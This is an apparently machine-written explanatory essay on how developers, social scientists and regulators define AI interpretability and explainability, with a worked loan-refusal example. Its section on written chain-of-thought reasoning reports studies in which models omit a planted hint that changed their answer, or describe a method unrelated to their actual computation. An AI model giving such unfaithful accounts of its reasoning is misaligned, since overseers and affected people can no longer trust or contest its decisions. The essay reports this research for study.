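# Whether one taxonomy of AI interpretability can serve developers, social scientists and regulators

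## The disputed words, the three audiences and a worked loan refusal

Interpretability, explainability and transparency are three names for the broad demand that people be able to understand what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does and why. The demand became pressing with machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from examples instead of following a programmer's. Engineers call the resulting set of rules a model. Some models are formulas short enough to fit on an index card. Others, especially deep neural networks, pass information through so many layers of calculation that even their developers cannot always tell which factors produced a given output.

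Engineers, social scientists and lawmakers use the three words to mean different things. *AI in the UK* (2018), a report by Britain's House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, noted that the terminology of its witnesses "varied widely". Many spoke of transparency and others of interpretability or explainability, "sometimes interchangeably". The committee chose the word intelligibility for the whole subject and distinguished two approaches within it. Technical transparency meant that experts could see how a system works, for instance by reading its source code. Explainability meant that developers built a system so that it could set out the information and logic behind its decisions.

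That settled little beyond the wording of one report. The committee concluded that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on a person's life unless the system can generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. It also accepted that explanations have to vary with the audience. The owner of a self-driving car may ask why it chose a certain route, while an accident investigator will want far more detail about why the same car crashed. An answer that satisfies the owner would not satisfy the investigator, so "full and satisfactory" has no fixed meaning until somebody specifies the audience.

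One response is to agree on definitions. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) proposed a single terminology for technical developers and social scientists, partly so that regulators could write clearer rules. It is an open question whether any single terminology can serve all three groups. Alternatively, each field could keep its own definitions, and somebody could maintain a translation between them.

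The meanings of the words have remained unsettled since the Lords reported. Of the fifteen people from industry and academia interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven treated explainability and interpretability as interchangeable, while ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of the particular output. At least two interviewees therefore held both views. Fifteen interviews cannot show how common this mixture is, but specialists report the same problem in print. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of the field, notes that papers with "explainability" in the title are sometimes about interpretability and vice versa, which makes the literature hard to follow "(even for us)". Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, traces many of the differences to the intuitions of separate disciplines.

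Some researchers are moving towards separating the two terms. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) cites surveys that find the distinction increasingly common, and Graziani and colleagues found more machine-learning papers that draw it than don't. But the papers that draw the distinction do not all define it the same way, so this is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks.

The problem is easiest to see when someone has to approve a system. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), on software that reads tissue images, lists three situations in which the distinctions matter: documenting the evidence that a model works, comparing methods across studies, and answering a clinical or regulatory reviewer who asks what a claim about a model means. It also describes similar confusion over "validation", which has substantially different meanings in machine learning,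 laboratory practice, regulatory science and business.

### What each audience wants to do

The split is older than machine learning. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) describes the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which applied hand-written rules to fields such as medicine and geology. Their developers needed explanations for testing, and their users needed them to trust the advice. Because the rules were explicit, a program could print a trace of every step it had taken. Developers often found these traces hard to read. End users could make little sense of them because the steps did not resemble a human expert's reasoning, so even a complete trace did not explain the advice to them.

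Preece and colleagues blame today's disagreement over words on the same cause, which is that different communities have different purposes. Three audiences matter most in this dispute.

Developers want an account of a model that helps them test, debug and strengthen it. They work alongside researchers who study neural networks for their own sake and who, according to Preece and colleagues, tend to say "interpretability" rather than "explainability".

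Social scientists, including psychologists, sociologists and researchers in human-computer interaction, want to find out how people understand a model. Their evidence comes from the people who receive the explanations. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) starts from the questions that users ask and separates some that "why?" alone doesn't distinguish. Users ask "Why not?" when they want to know why the output differs from the one they expected, and "How to be that?" when they want to know what would have to change to get a different output.

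Regulators, auditors, courts and lawmakers want to hold someone accountable for a model. They want assurance that a system is fair, that an outsider can audit it and that its use complies with the law. Preece and colleagues put social scientists and policymakers in one community, which they call ethicists. This section separates them because finding out what a refused applicant understood differs from deciding whether the refusal was lawful.

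The refused applicant belongs to none of the three audiences. Social scientists study such applicants and regulators protect them, but applicants seldom write the papers that define the terms. The audiences are also roles more than kinds of people. Preece and colleagues give the example of a criminologist who builds a predictive tool, uses it in research and worries about its effects on society. The criminologist therefore has a developer's, a user's and an ethicist's reasons for wanting an explanation.

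Researchers disagree about how far the needs of these groups can be reconciled. Preece and colleagues consider them broadly compatible, though not identical. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) argues that the formality and documentation regulators and auditors require may conflict with the simplicity end users want and the efficiency developers want. If the needs are compatible, a shared vocabulary only has to contain enough distinctions. If they conflict, a definition strict enough for an auditor will exclude accounts that a layperson finds useful, however well it is drafted.

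### Definitions, glossaries and taxonomies

A definition fixes the meaning of one term, and a glossary lists definitions. A taxonomy also states how the terms relate, especially which are broader and which are narrower. Hlava's *Taxonomy, Thesaurus, or Ontology* quotes NISO Z39.19, an American standard for vocabularies, which defines a taxonomy as "a collection of controlled vocabulary terms organized into a hierarchical structure". A controlled term is one from an agreed list.

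Much of the disagreement about AI is over the hierarchy of terms, and a glossary can hide this. Several sources arrange almost the same few terms in different orders: Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*; the Lords committee; *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018); *To explain or not to explain*, on AI that supports clinical decisions; and *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025), which proposes definitions for use in regulation.

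| Work | Broadest term | Terms or approaches under it |
|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Interpretability | Transparency; post-hoc explanation |
| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | Intelligibility | Technical transparency; explainability |
| *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* | Transparency | Interpretable AI; explainable AI |
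| *To explain or not to explain* | Explainability | Interpretable algorithms; explainable algorithms |
| *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* | Transparency | Interpretability; explainability |

Each of the four words is the broadest term in somebody's usage. Suppose a contract requires a "transparent" system. Lipton treats separate explanations of an unreadable model as distinct from transparency, so supplying one would not meet the requirement. *A Multidisciplinary Survey* treats explaining a model as one of the two ways to make a system transparent, so the same explanation could meet it. Two parties could therefore sign the contract in good faith and disagree about whether the supplier had delivered.

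### Two distinctions beneath the words

Two pairs of terms have more stable meanings than the umbrella terms. One pair, "inherently interpretable" and "post-hoc", concerns where the explanation comes from. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes an inherently interpretable model as one whose design already contains the explanation. Classic examples are a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of questions, and a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure after training. One common procedure changes each input slightly and measures how much the output changes, on the assumption that a large change means the input is important.

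Post-hoc explanations and inherently interpretable models carry different risks. Madsen and colleagues ask whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects the model's logic. A post-hoc explanation can fail this test and still be convincing. They add that models with a reputation for being inherently interpretable have sometimes failed it too, often because only part of the model was built to be readable. The names are also confusing, because an "interpretable machine learning technique" is often a method for explaining a model that is not interpretable, as *A Multidisciplinary Survey* points out.

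The other pair concerns scope. A global explanation describes the whole model, and a local explanation describes one output. The same person may need both. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* gives the example of a doctor who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when first learning to use it, and later wants its reasoning about one particular patient. The two pairs are independent. Reading all of a small decision tree gives a global explanation, and following the branches that a single case took gives a local one.

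### One refusal, four answers

The lender, formula and applicant in this example are invented. The type of model is not: Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, builds its scores with logistic regression, a method based on a weighted sum, and cites interpretability as a reason. The invented lender uses a plain weighted sum:

score = 50 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 8 × missed payments + 2 × years at address

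The lender accepts any applicant who scores 70 or more. One applicant has an income of 40,000, three missed payments and four years at the same address. The score is 50 + 20 − 24 + 8 = 54, so the lender refuses the loan, and the applicant asks why.

The lender could answer with the formula and the pass mark. This answer is global and complete. Anyone who can do the arithmetic can reproduce the score of 54 and score every other applicant. It also shows how the model weighs one factor against another. One missed payment takes off 8 points, as many as an extra 16,000 of income or four more years at an address would add. But the applicant would still have to work out why this application failed, and a formula alone does not satisfy EU data protection law.

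A feature attribution gives each of the applicant's inputs a share of the responsibility for the result, measured against a baseline. Here the baseline is an average applicant with an income of 44,000, one missed payment and six years at the same address, who scores 50 + 22 − 8 + 12 = 76. Each input's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the two applicants' values for that input.

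| Input | Applicant | Average | Weight | Share of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 44 | 0.5 | 0.5 × (40 − 44) = −2 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 1 | −8 | −8 × (3 − 1) = −16 |
| Years at address | 4 | 6 | 2 | 2 × (4 − 6) = −4 |

The shares add up to −22, which is the gap between 76 and 54. Missed payments account for 16 of the 22 points. This answer is local, and its figures hold only for the chosen baseline.

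A counterfactual describes what would have had to differ for this applicant to succeed, without comparing them with other people. The applicant scored 54, which is 16 points short of the 70 needed for the loan. Two fewer missed payments would have brought the score to 70, but one fewer would have brought it only to 62, and the lender would still have refused. This kind of explanation answers the "How to be that?" question from *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*. The question usually has more than one correct answer, so somebody has to choose which to give the applicant. Here, an income of 72,000 or twelve years at the address would also have been enough.

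The lender could also leave out the numbers and describe its procedure and the principles behind it. It takes the same three facts from every application. Higher income and a longer stay at one address count in an applicant's favour, missed payments count against them, and everyone needs the same minimum score, which this application did not reach. This explanation fits a second everyday meaning of transparency. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, distinguishes seeing clearly through an object from being able to justify a process because it is open to inspection, and holds that transparent AI needs both.

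All four answers are true, but they become available at different times. The lender could publish the formula and the procedure before anyone applied, while the attribution and the counterfactual need an actual applicant. Chris Reed, a professor of electronic commerce law, made a related point when he told the Lords committee that a law requiring transparency has to make clear whether it means a decision process that someone can explain in advance or one that testing can uncover afterwards.

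The example is deliberately easy because the whole model is one line of arithmetic. Nobody can object that the attribution or the counterfactual misrepresents it, as they might with a neural network. But the disagreement over words remains. A developer may call the formula the interpretation because it is what the model computes, while a colleague looking for an error may reserve the word for the attribution. A social scientist may say that nothing counts as an interpretation until the applicant can use it, and point to the counterfactual. A regulator may want the account of the procedure, which someone can check against the lender's conduct. If a rule required the lender to give "an interpretation of the decision", each of them could send the applicant a different letter and believe that the lender had complied.

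## What machine-learning researchers mean by interpretability

The lender's developers could disagree among themselves about the refusal letter, because machine-learning researchers use "interpretability" in different ways. Some mean a property of a model's form, and others mean the model's effect on a person who studies it. Since about 2020, a growing group has used the word for research on what happens inside neural networks. Each use has its own test, and a model that passes one can fail another.

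### Lipton's analysis of 2016

When Lipton reviewed the field in 2016, papers routinely claimed that a model was interpretable without saying what that meant. He reasoned that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down, or the term was ill-defined and the claims had a "quasi-scientific character". He concluded that the term was ill-defined.

He also asked why people want interpretability. People usually judge a model by comparing its predictions with the right answers, and they ask for interpretability when that comparison leaves out something they care about. He discusses a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk than others. The data supported this, because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment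 that was keeping them alive. The problem did not show up in the accuracy score, but a person who could read the model might have noticed it.

Lipton sorted the proposed meanings into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretability, which concerns what else people can learn from it. He then split transparency into three properties.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The loan formula meets this test, but a formula of the same kind with ten thousand inputs would not. Lipton therefore denied that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable by nature, and pointed out that a big one can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. With a decision tree, though, a person may be able to trace one case quickly even when the whole tree is too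 large to take in.

Decomposability requires each part of a model, whether an input, parameter or calculation, to have an intuitive meaning, as the −8 for a missed payment does in the loan formula. If the lender replaced the names of the inputs with anonymous codes, people could still simulate the model but could no longer say what its parts meant. Lipton warned against trusting these meanings too far, because a model may link vaccination with a higher or a lower risk of flu depending on whether it also accounts for old age or weak immunity.

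Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. It requires a mathematical proof of how that procedure behaves, for example that training a linear model always arrives at one unique solution. Researchers had no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Such a proof reassures a developer who has to retrain the model on new data, but it doesn't explain to a refused applicant why they were refused.

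Post-hoc interpretability is less demanding than transparency, because an explanation in words, a visualisation or a similar past case can be useful without revealing the mechanism. People explain their own decisions in this way, although nobody can follow the computation in their brains. Lipton observed that humans have none of the three kinds of transparency, so anyone who calls human decision-makers interpretable must mean the post-hoc kind. He gave no single test for whether a post-hoc explanation succeeds. When discussing a legal right to explanation, he left open how anyone could prove that an explanation was correct and "not merely appeasing".

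### Doshi-Velez and Kim's tests

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) tried to supply the missing tests. They defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". This definition makes explaining part of interpretability, so it rules out a contrast between the two words. It also means that whether a model is interpretable depends on whether a person can understand it, whereas most of Lipton's properties belong to the model or its training.

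They did not think that every system needs interpretability. A system can do without it when errors have no serious consequences or the problem is well understood, as in sorting letters by postal code. People need interpretability when they cannot fully write down what they want from a system. For instance, a lender may want fair decisions but have a notion of fairness too abstract to program.

Their main contribution was a classification of evaluations, which the table applies to the invented lender.

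| Evaluation | Who does what | A possible test for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Real users do the real task | Do loan officers catch more of the model's mistakes when they have the explanation? |
| Human-grounded | Laypeople do a simplified task | Can participants who see the formula and an application predict the score? |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody takes part; researchers measure a stand-in | Does this formula use fewer inputs than a rival formula? |

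Application-grounded tests give the strongest evidence because they directly measure whether an explanation serves its purpose, but they are slow and expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how well explanations written by people help others do the same task.

Human-grounded tests are cheaper. Participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output, or say what would have to change to produce a different output. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. The same standard applies to a readable model and to a separate explanation of an unreadable one, so a neural network with a good explanation could score higher than a long formula that is transparent in principle.

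Functionally grounded tests need no participants, but they rely on evidence from experiments that had them. Counting inputs is informative only if somebody has shown that people understand models with fewer inputs better. Doshi-Velez and Kim also asked how to compare a model that relies on a few inputs with one that relies on a few typical cases, which cannot be done by counting.

### Rudin's opposition to explained black boxes

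The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objected to treating readable models and explained ones alike. In a 2019 article she urged people to stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) summarise her view that people can interpret a model designed to be understood but can only explain a large black-box network.

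Under this usage, adding an explanation to a finished black box does not make it interpretable. Success means having a readable model that performs the task well enough, and the obvious test is to build one and compare its accuracy with the black box's. The lender's formula would count as a success unless a neural network predicted repayment much better.

Saphra and Wiegreffe report that this position has lost support as AI has become more capable. Readable models often perform worse, and people may still not understand them, an objection Lipton also raised. They add that machine-learning researchers have also abandoned the distinction between explanation and interpretation. This is hard to reconcile with Graziani and colleagues' finding that more machine-learning papers draw the distinction than don't. The difference may arise because Saphra and Wiegreffe write mainly about language models,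 which no known short formula could replace.

### Mechanistic interpretability step by step

Researchers who cannot replace a network can try to find out how it computes its outputs. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who used it in a series of posts that OpenAI researchers began in 2020. A later definition from the same line of work compared it to reverse engineering a compiled program into readable source code.

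A recent example is *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, which the network's layers update in turn. After the last layer, a fixed calculation converts the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine what the model writes next. Gurnee and colleagues inspect the numbers in the middle layers, where they have no obvious meaning.

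Their method, the Jacobian lens, translates the middle numbers into words. It starts from a question about cause: if the numbers at one layer changed slightly, how would the numbers at the final layer change? A Jacobian is a table of such effects. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the list of numbers at layer ℓ for the token at position t, and h(final, t′) is the list at the final layer for that position or a later one. The average is taken over positions and a thousand sample texts, because a single text would mix the model's general tendency to bring up a concept with how it was using that concept at the time. Multiplying a layer's numbers by J(ℓ) and applying the model's usual final calculation gives a ranked list of the words that those numbers, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

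One test prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model correctly continued with 8. In the middle layers the word "spider" appeared in the lens, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. This suggests a mechanism in which the model first identifies the animal and then uses that result to find the number of legs.

The readout alone doesn't prove this, because "spider" could be a by-product that plays no part in the answer. Gurnee and colleagues therefore swapped the part of the numbers that stood for "spider" with the part that stood for "ant", left everything else as it was and let the calculation continue. The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6. On a set of 50 such prompts, swapping in a random alternative of the same kind produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with each of the larger models, Sonnet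 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Another possibility was that the numbers for "spider" already included a trace of "8", so the swap might have changed the answer directly. In that case, swapping the animals and swapping the answers should take effect at the same depth in the network. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier than swaps of the answer, which supports the two-step account.

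The researchers also checked whether the lens had found the part of the network's representation that matters to its answer. They located each intermediate concept by a separate method and divided its representation into a part the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part explained only about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers held the readable part fixed.

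This is strong evidence about particular computations, but much weaker evidence that anyone can now read the whole model. Three in ten swaps failed even in the larger models. The lens shows only concepts that fit in a single token, and a readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Some readouts made no sense to the researchers. Information can also affect the output without appearing in the lens. In one experiment, the model broke lines of text at about the right width although the lens showed no number for the width. Gurnee and colleagues therefore don't claim that watching the lens would be enough to detect a harmful plan.

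Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. The company invited outside experts to respond. According to the introduction to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on a model with publicly available parameters. Other researchers have begun to use the lens. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies it to find out which words a given internal direction disposes a model to say, but does not test the original claims.

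The swap experiments also measure something different from what Doshi-Velez and Kim had in mind. They show what the network does after an intervention, but not whether reading the lens helps a person predict the model or make better decisions with it.

### The dispute over "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe found that researchers use "mechanistic" in four senses.

| Sense | What counts as mechanistic interpretability |
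|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network |
| Broad technical | Any research that describes a network's internals |
| Narrow cultural | Any research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community |
| Broad cultural | Any research on AI interpretability |

The work of Gurnee and colleagues meets the narrow technical definition because they change the network's internals and observe the effect. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. The spider experiment would probably not meet it, since Gurnee and colleagues do not know what brings a concept into the part of the network that the lens reads. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that most early mechanistic work does not meet it either.

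The cultural senses of "mechanistic interpretability" come from the term's history. Olah coined it when interpretability research was mostly about images and usually produced maps of the pixels that had most influenced an output. Many researchers had begun to distrust these maps, and he wanted to distinguish his work from them. His colleagues then turned to language models, where another community had been analysing the internals of networks since at least 2016. The newcomers published mostly on blogs and forums, and many had entered the field out of concern that AI might threaten human survival. Established researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing known methods.

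The line between mechanistic and other interpretability research soon stopped depending on technique. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and taste in research. Nanda classified one method as mechanistic but not the paper that the guide credits for it. The community also adopted a form of gradient-based feature attribution, the kind of method the name was supposed to exclude. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite the language researcher Jacob Andreas, who suspected that the label was "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

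The label attracted students and grants, and according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many of the established researchers adopted it. But *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) says that academics have not broadly adopted the term. Saphra and Wiegreffe support their account with a history and public statements, not a count of papers, so it remains unclear how far the label has spread.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) tries to narrow the meaning again. It restricts the term to explanations of the model itself that are "ontic" (about things that really exist in the network), causal and falsifiable. This definition deliberately excludes neighbouring approaches, though the paper does not call them useless, and it would also exclude much of the work now called mechanistic. Until more people accept such a definition, a reader who sees "mechanistic" in a paper's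 title has to check the method to know what the word means there.

### Written reasoning as explanation

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before their final answer. This text is easy to take for an explanation of the answer because it is in ordinary language, needs no special tools to read and looks like the working that a teacher asks a pupil to show. It also comes before the answer, so it seems less like a justification made up afterwards.

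Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's written chain of thought gives only an impression of transparency. They say the text can mislead and is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". The text is itself an output of the network, so a model can write out a plausible method for solving a problem while its internal calculation follows another. Dehaene and colleagues cite earlier work from Anthropic in which a language model added numbers correctly but described a method that had little to do with its actual computation.

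Researchers often test a model's written reasoning by planting a hint. Suppose a language model approves the loan application. A tester then adds a note that the branch manager expects a refusal, and the model now refuses. If the written reasoning discusses only the missed payments, the tester counts it as unfaithful because it omits the note, which changed the outcome. Mehta (2025) ran such tests on more than 9,000 cases in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* and describes the result as systematic underreporting.

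Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, because a network does many things at once and any short narrative must omit some of them. They argue that the hint test wrongly classifies incomplete accounts as false. In some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test were faithful according to other measures. They also found that the models mentioned hints far more often when they had a larger budget for producing their answers.

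The reply weakens the inference that an explanation misdescribes the computation if it omits a cause. It is less helpful to anyone who depends on the explanation. The missed payments may really have counted against the loan applicant, but the manager's note turned an approval into a refusal, and an applicant who never hears of the note cannot object to it.

There is also some evidence that models use their written steps to reach their answers. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the part of the network that their lens reads and gave the model mathematics problems. Its performance fell much less when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly. They suggest that the model was storing some intermediate results in the text instead. This makes the text part of the computation, at least for such problems, but the text may still leave out some of what influenced the answer.

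### What practitioners said in interviews

*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* shows how people who work with language systems use the words. The researchers approached 94 specialists and interviewed 15, who lived in nine countries and had two to ten years of experience. The interviews took place over Zoom between December 2023 and September 2024, with two researchers at each. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the answers into themes. The paper lists ten interviewees from industry and five from universities, but its limitations section counts nine and six.

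The interviewees had to define interpretability and explainability and say how they differ. Ten answers tied interpretability to the model's internals, and ten defined explainability as an account of a model's output, in one interviewee's words "regardless of the model's inner workings and process". Even those who used the terms interchangeably saw explainability as broader. The interviewees received the questions in advance, so some may have prepared a distinction that they don't use at work.

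All fifteen interviewees used post-hoc methods that vary the input and treat the model as a black box, so at least ten used tools that do not examine what they themselves called the subject of interpretability. Six also used gradient-based methods, which do require access to the model. Eleven said their methods were insufficient for their goals. The study does not attribute this dissatisfaction to terminology, and the interviewees had other complaints, including the amount of computation that explanations require and the lack of agreed ways to evaluate them.

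Most participants wanted common definitions. They thought these would help newcomers and make explanation methods easier to adopt, and a data scientist at a delivery company said that definitions matter especially for products that affect people's lives. Participants also described ambiguous terminology as an obstacle to adoption. The practitioners used terms in a fairly simple and consistent way, and usage varied more among the academics, who write the definitions. With only fifteen participants, this difference may not hold more widely.

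### Whether usage has converged

By late 2026, machine-learning researchers had not agreed on how interpretability relates to explainability. Zhong finds three positions in the literature. Some researchers hold that an interpretable model can explain its outputs by default. Others hold that an explainable model is interpretable by default, but that an interpretable model may fail to give a valid explanation. A third group uses the two terms interchangeably. Zhong chose the literature to illustrate different views, so the review cannot show which position is the most common or whether one is becoming more common.

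Researchers agree more about testing. Zhong reports that they commonly sort evaluations into the three kinds that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed nine years earlier. Researchers who disagree about whether an account is an interpretation or an explanation can still agree to test whether it helps a doctor spot an error.

Zhong also proposes new definitions. Interpretability is the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding from something, and explainability is the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an event understandable. Under these definitions, the same loan formula is interpretable to an accountant but perhaps not to the applicant. Inspecting the model cannot settle whether it is interpretable to a particular person, and Zhong accepts that someone would have to study the people who receive the account.

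## What social scientists mean by explanation and understanding

If the same formula is interpretable to an accountant but not to an applicant, interpretability cannot be a property of the formula alone. Psychologists reached a similar view of explanation long before anyone applied it to machine learning. Denis Hilton pointed out that the verb "explain" involves three things, as in "someone explains something to someone". The lender's formula can only be the "something", so whether an explanation has taken place depends on what happens between the lender and the applicant.

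The best-known case for bringing this research into AI is *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) by Miller, a computer scientist. He surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and complained that most AI researchers relied on their own intuition about what makes an explanation good. In *Explainable AI* (2017), he and his colleagues likened this to inmates running an asylum, because the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help a layperson.

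Miller defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can understand the cause of a decision, and treats explainability as the same thing. He separates both from justification, which gives reasons why a decision is good but may not describe how the system reached it. "Lending to people who miss payments is risky" would justify the loan refusal even if the formula had ignored missed payments.

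He also separates explaining from finding causes. He calls showing someone a list of causes "causal attribution" and says it does not necessarily explain anything to them. By this standard, the feature attribution for the refused loan is only raw material for an explanation.

### Why this rather than that

According to Miller, people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. He calls the actual event the fact and the expected alternative the foil. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since the heat was a reason to do either.

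People often leave the foil unspoken. When the applicant asks "Why did you refuse me?", the lender may have to guess which of these comparisons the applicant has in mind.

| Unspoken comparison | The other case | What made the difference |
|---|---|---|
| "Rather than accept me" | The same applicant with one missed payment, who scores 70 | Two missed payments |
| "When you accepted my sister" | Income 40,000, three missed payments, twelve years at her address: 70 | Eight years at the address |
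| "When you accepted me two years ago" | Income 40,000, no missed payments, two years at the address: 74 | Three missed payments since then |

Missed payments cannot explain why the applicant and the sister got different scores, because they lowered both scores equally. Yet they had the largest share in the feature attribution, which compared the applicant with an average applicant. Miller suggests using a typical case as the foil when nobody knows which foil the person has in mind, so the average applicant would be a sensible guess, though it could be wrong.

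The counterfactual from the loan example assumes the foil in the top row. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) describes counterfactual explanations as contrastive in Miller's sense. They are better suited to an applicant who wants to be accepted than to one who suspects the lender favoured a relative.

Contrastive questions also have the practical advantage that people can answer them completely without knowing every cause, because they need to know only what differs between two cases. *Explainable AI* takes this point from the philosopher Peter Lipton. But Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, deny that every why-question has a foil. They argue that people also ask about plain facts out of curiosity, and that the answer must then follow an unbroken chain of causes. An auditor who wants to know how the lender arrives at any score may be asking for such a chain.

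### A few causes, chosen for a listener

Even a short story about a car accident can contain more than thirty causes, but people mention only one or two. Miller reports experiments on how people choose which causes to mention. Kahneman and Tversky told participants that a Mr Jones had died in a crash on his way home, and asked them to complete a sentence beginning "if only". Participants tended to wish he had taken his usual route if the story said he had taken an unusual one, or that he had not left work early if it said he had. Other experiments found that people also favour causes that someone controlled or that break a social norm.

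Missed payments fit this pattern well. They are unusual, the applicant had at least some control over them and other people may disapprove of them. The pass mark of 70 also contributed to the refusal, but it applies to everyone, so people would tend to take it for granted. But the lender chose that pass mark, so a selection of causes that feels natural can leave out the lender's own part in the decision.

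Statistics make poor explanations unless a cause comes with them. Miller gives the example of a student who asks why they got 50% in an exam and won't be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. Similarly, "applicants like you often fail to repay" leaves a rejected loan applicant wondering what about them led to the rejection.

The choice of causes also depends on what the listener already knows. Hilton treated explanation as conversation, governed by the philosopher Paul Grice's rules: say what you believe to be true, say no more than necessary, be relevant and be clear. In one experiment, participants read a police report about an assault by a man called George and then explained it to a partner. Their explanations depended on whether the partner already knew about George or about the circumstances of the fight.

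Irrelevant information can do harm because listeners assume it is relevant. Participants in another study predicted a student's grades from the number of hours he studied each week. When the researchers added unrelated facts about him, the predictions became less extreme. The effect disappeared when the researchers said they had picked the facts at random. Similarly, a refusal letter that lists ten factors when only one mattered might make it harder for the applicant to understand that one.

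Most of this research is about how people explain accidents, objects and each other's behaviour. Miller's case for applying it to AI relies partly on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and so expect the same kind of explanation from them as from other people. This is plausible, but Miller does not test it in his survey.

### Meaning and mechanism

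In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Broniatowski (2021) also draws on the psychological literature, but to argue that interpretation and explanation are different mental processes. Miller does not make this distinction. An explanation tells people how the system produced an output, while an interpretation tells them what the output means for their goals and values. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation may be that the car's computer detected irregular fuel flow, and the driver's interpretation is that the car needs a mechanic.

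Broniatowski's longer example is a rejected rental application. The explanation lists the model's coefficients, applies them to the applicant's data and shows that the result falls below the threshold. The interpretation is that the applicant looks risky without a rental history and so needs to build one. For the refused loan, the explanation would be the calculation of the score, 54, and the pass mark of 70. The interpretation might be that the lender has doubts about repayment and that a better payment record would help.

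Broniatowski draws on fuzzy-trace theory, a psychological theory which holds that people store both a precise version of information and its simple gist. They prefer to decide using the least precise version that still makes a meaningful distinction. Somebody going to the beach may turn a 6.1342% chance of rain into "essentially no chance". People differ in how well they can derive the gist from the precise version, so Broniatowski recommends different outputs for different users.

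Broniatowski's usage nearly reverses that of many engineers. Most of the practitioners interviewed about language systems tied interpretability to a model's internals, which Broniatowski assigns to explanation. Rudin would call the lender's formula an interpretable model, but Broniatowski would count a list of its coefficients as an explanation, which the applicant might be unable to interpret. If a developer and a psychologist both promised the lender "interpretability", the developer might deliver an account of the model's internals and the psychologist an account the applicant can make sense of, when the lender needs both.

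Broniatowski's definition also leaves open whose goals matter. He ties interpretation to both the system's purpose and its users' goals, and in lending these can differ, since the loan officer wants to know whether to lend and the applicant wants to know what to do next. In *Evaluating the Explainability and Interpretability of AI Systems*, Broniatowski, Reyna and colleagues (2025) set out to measure the two properties separately with psychometric tests, because people often conflate them.

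### An experiment with apartment prices

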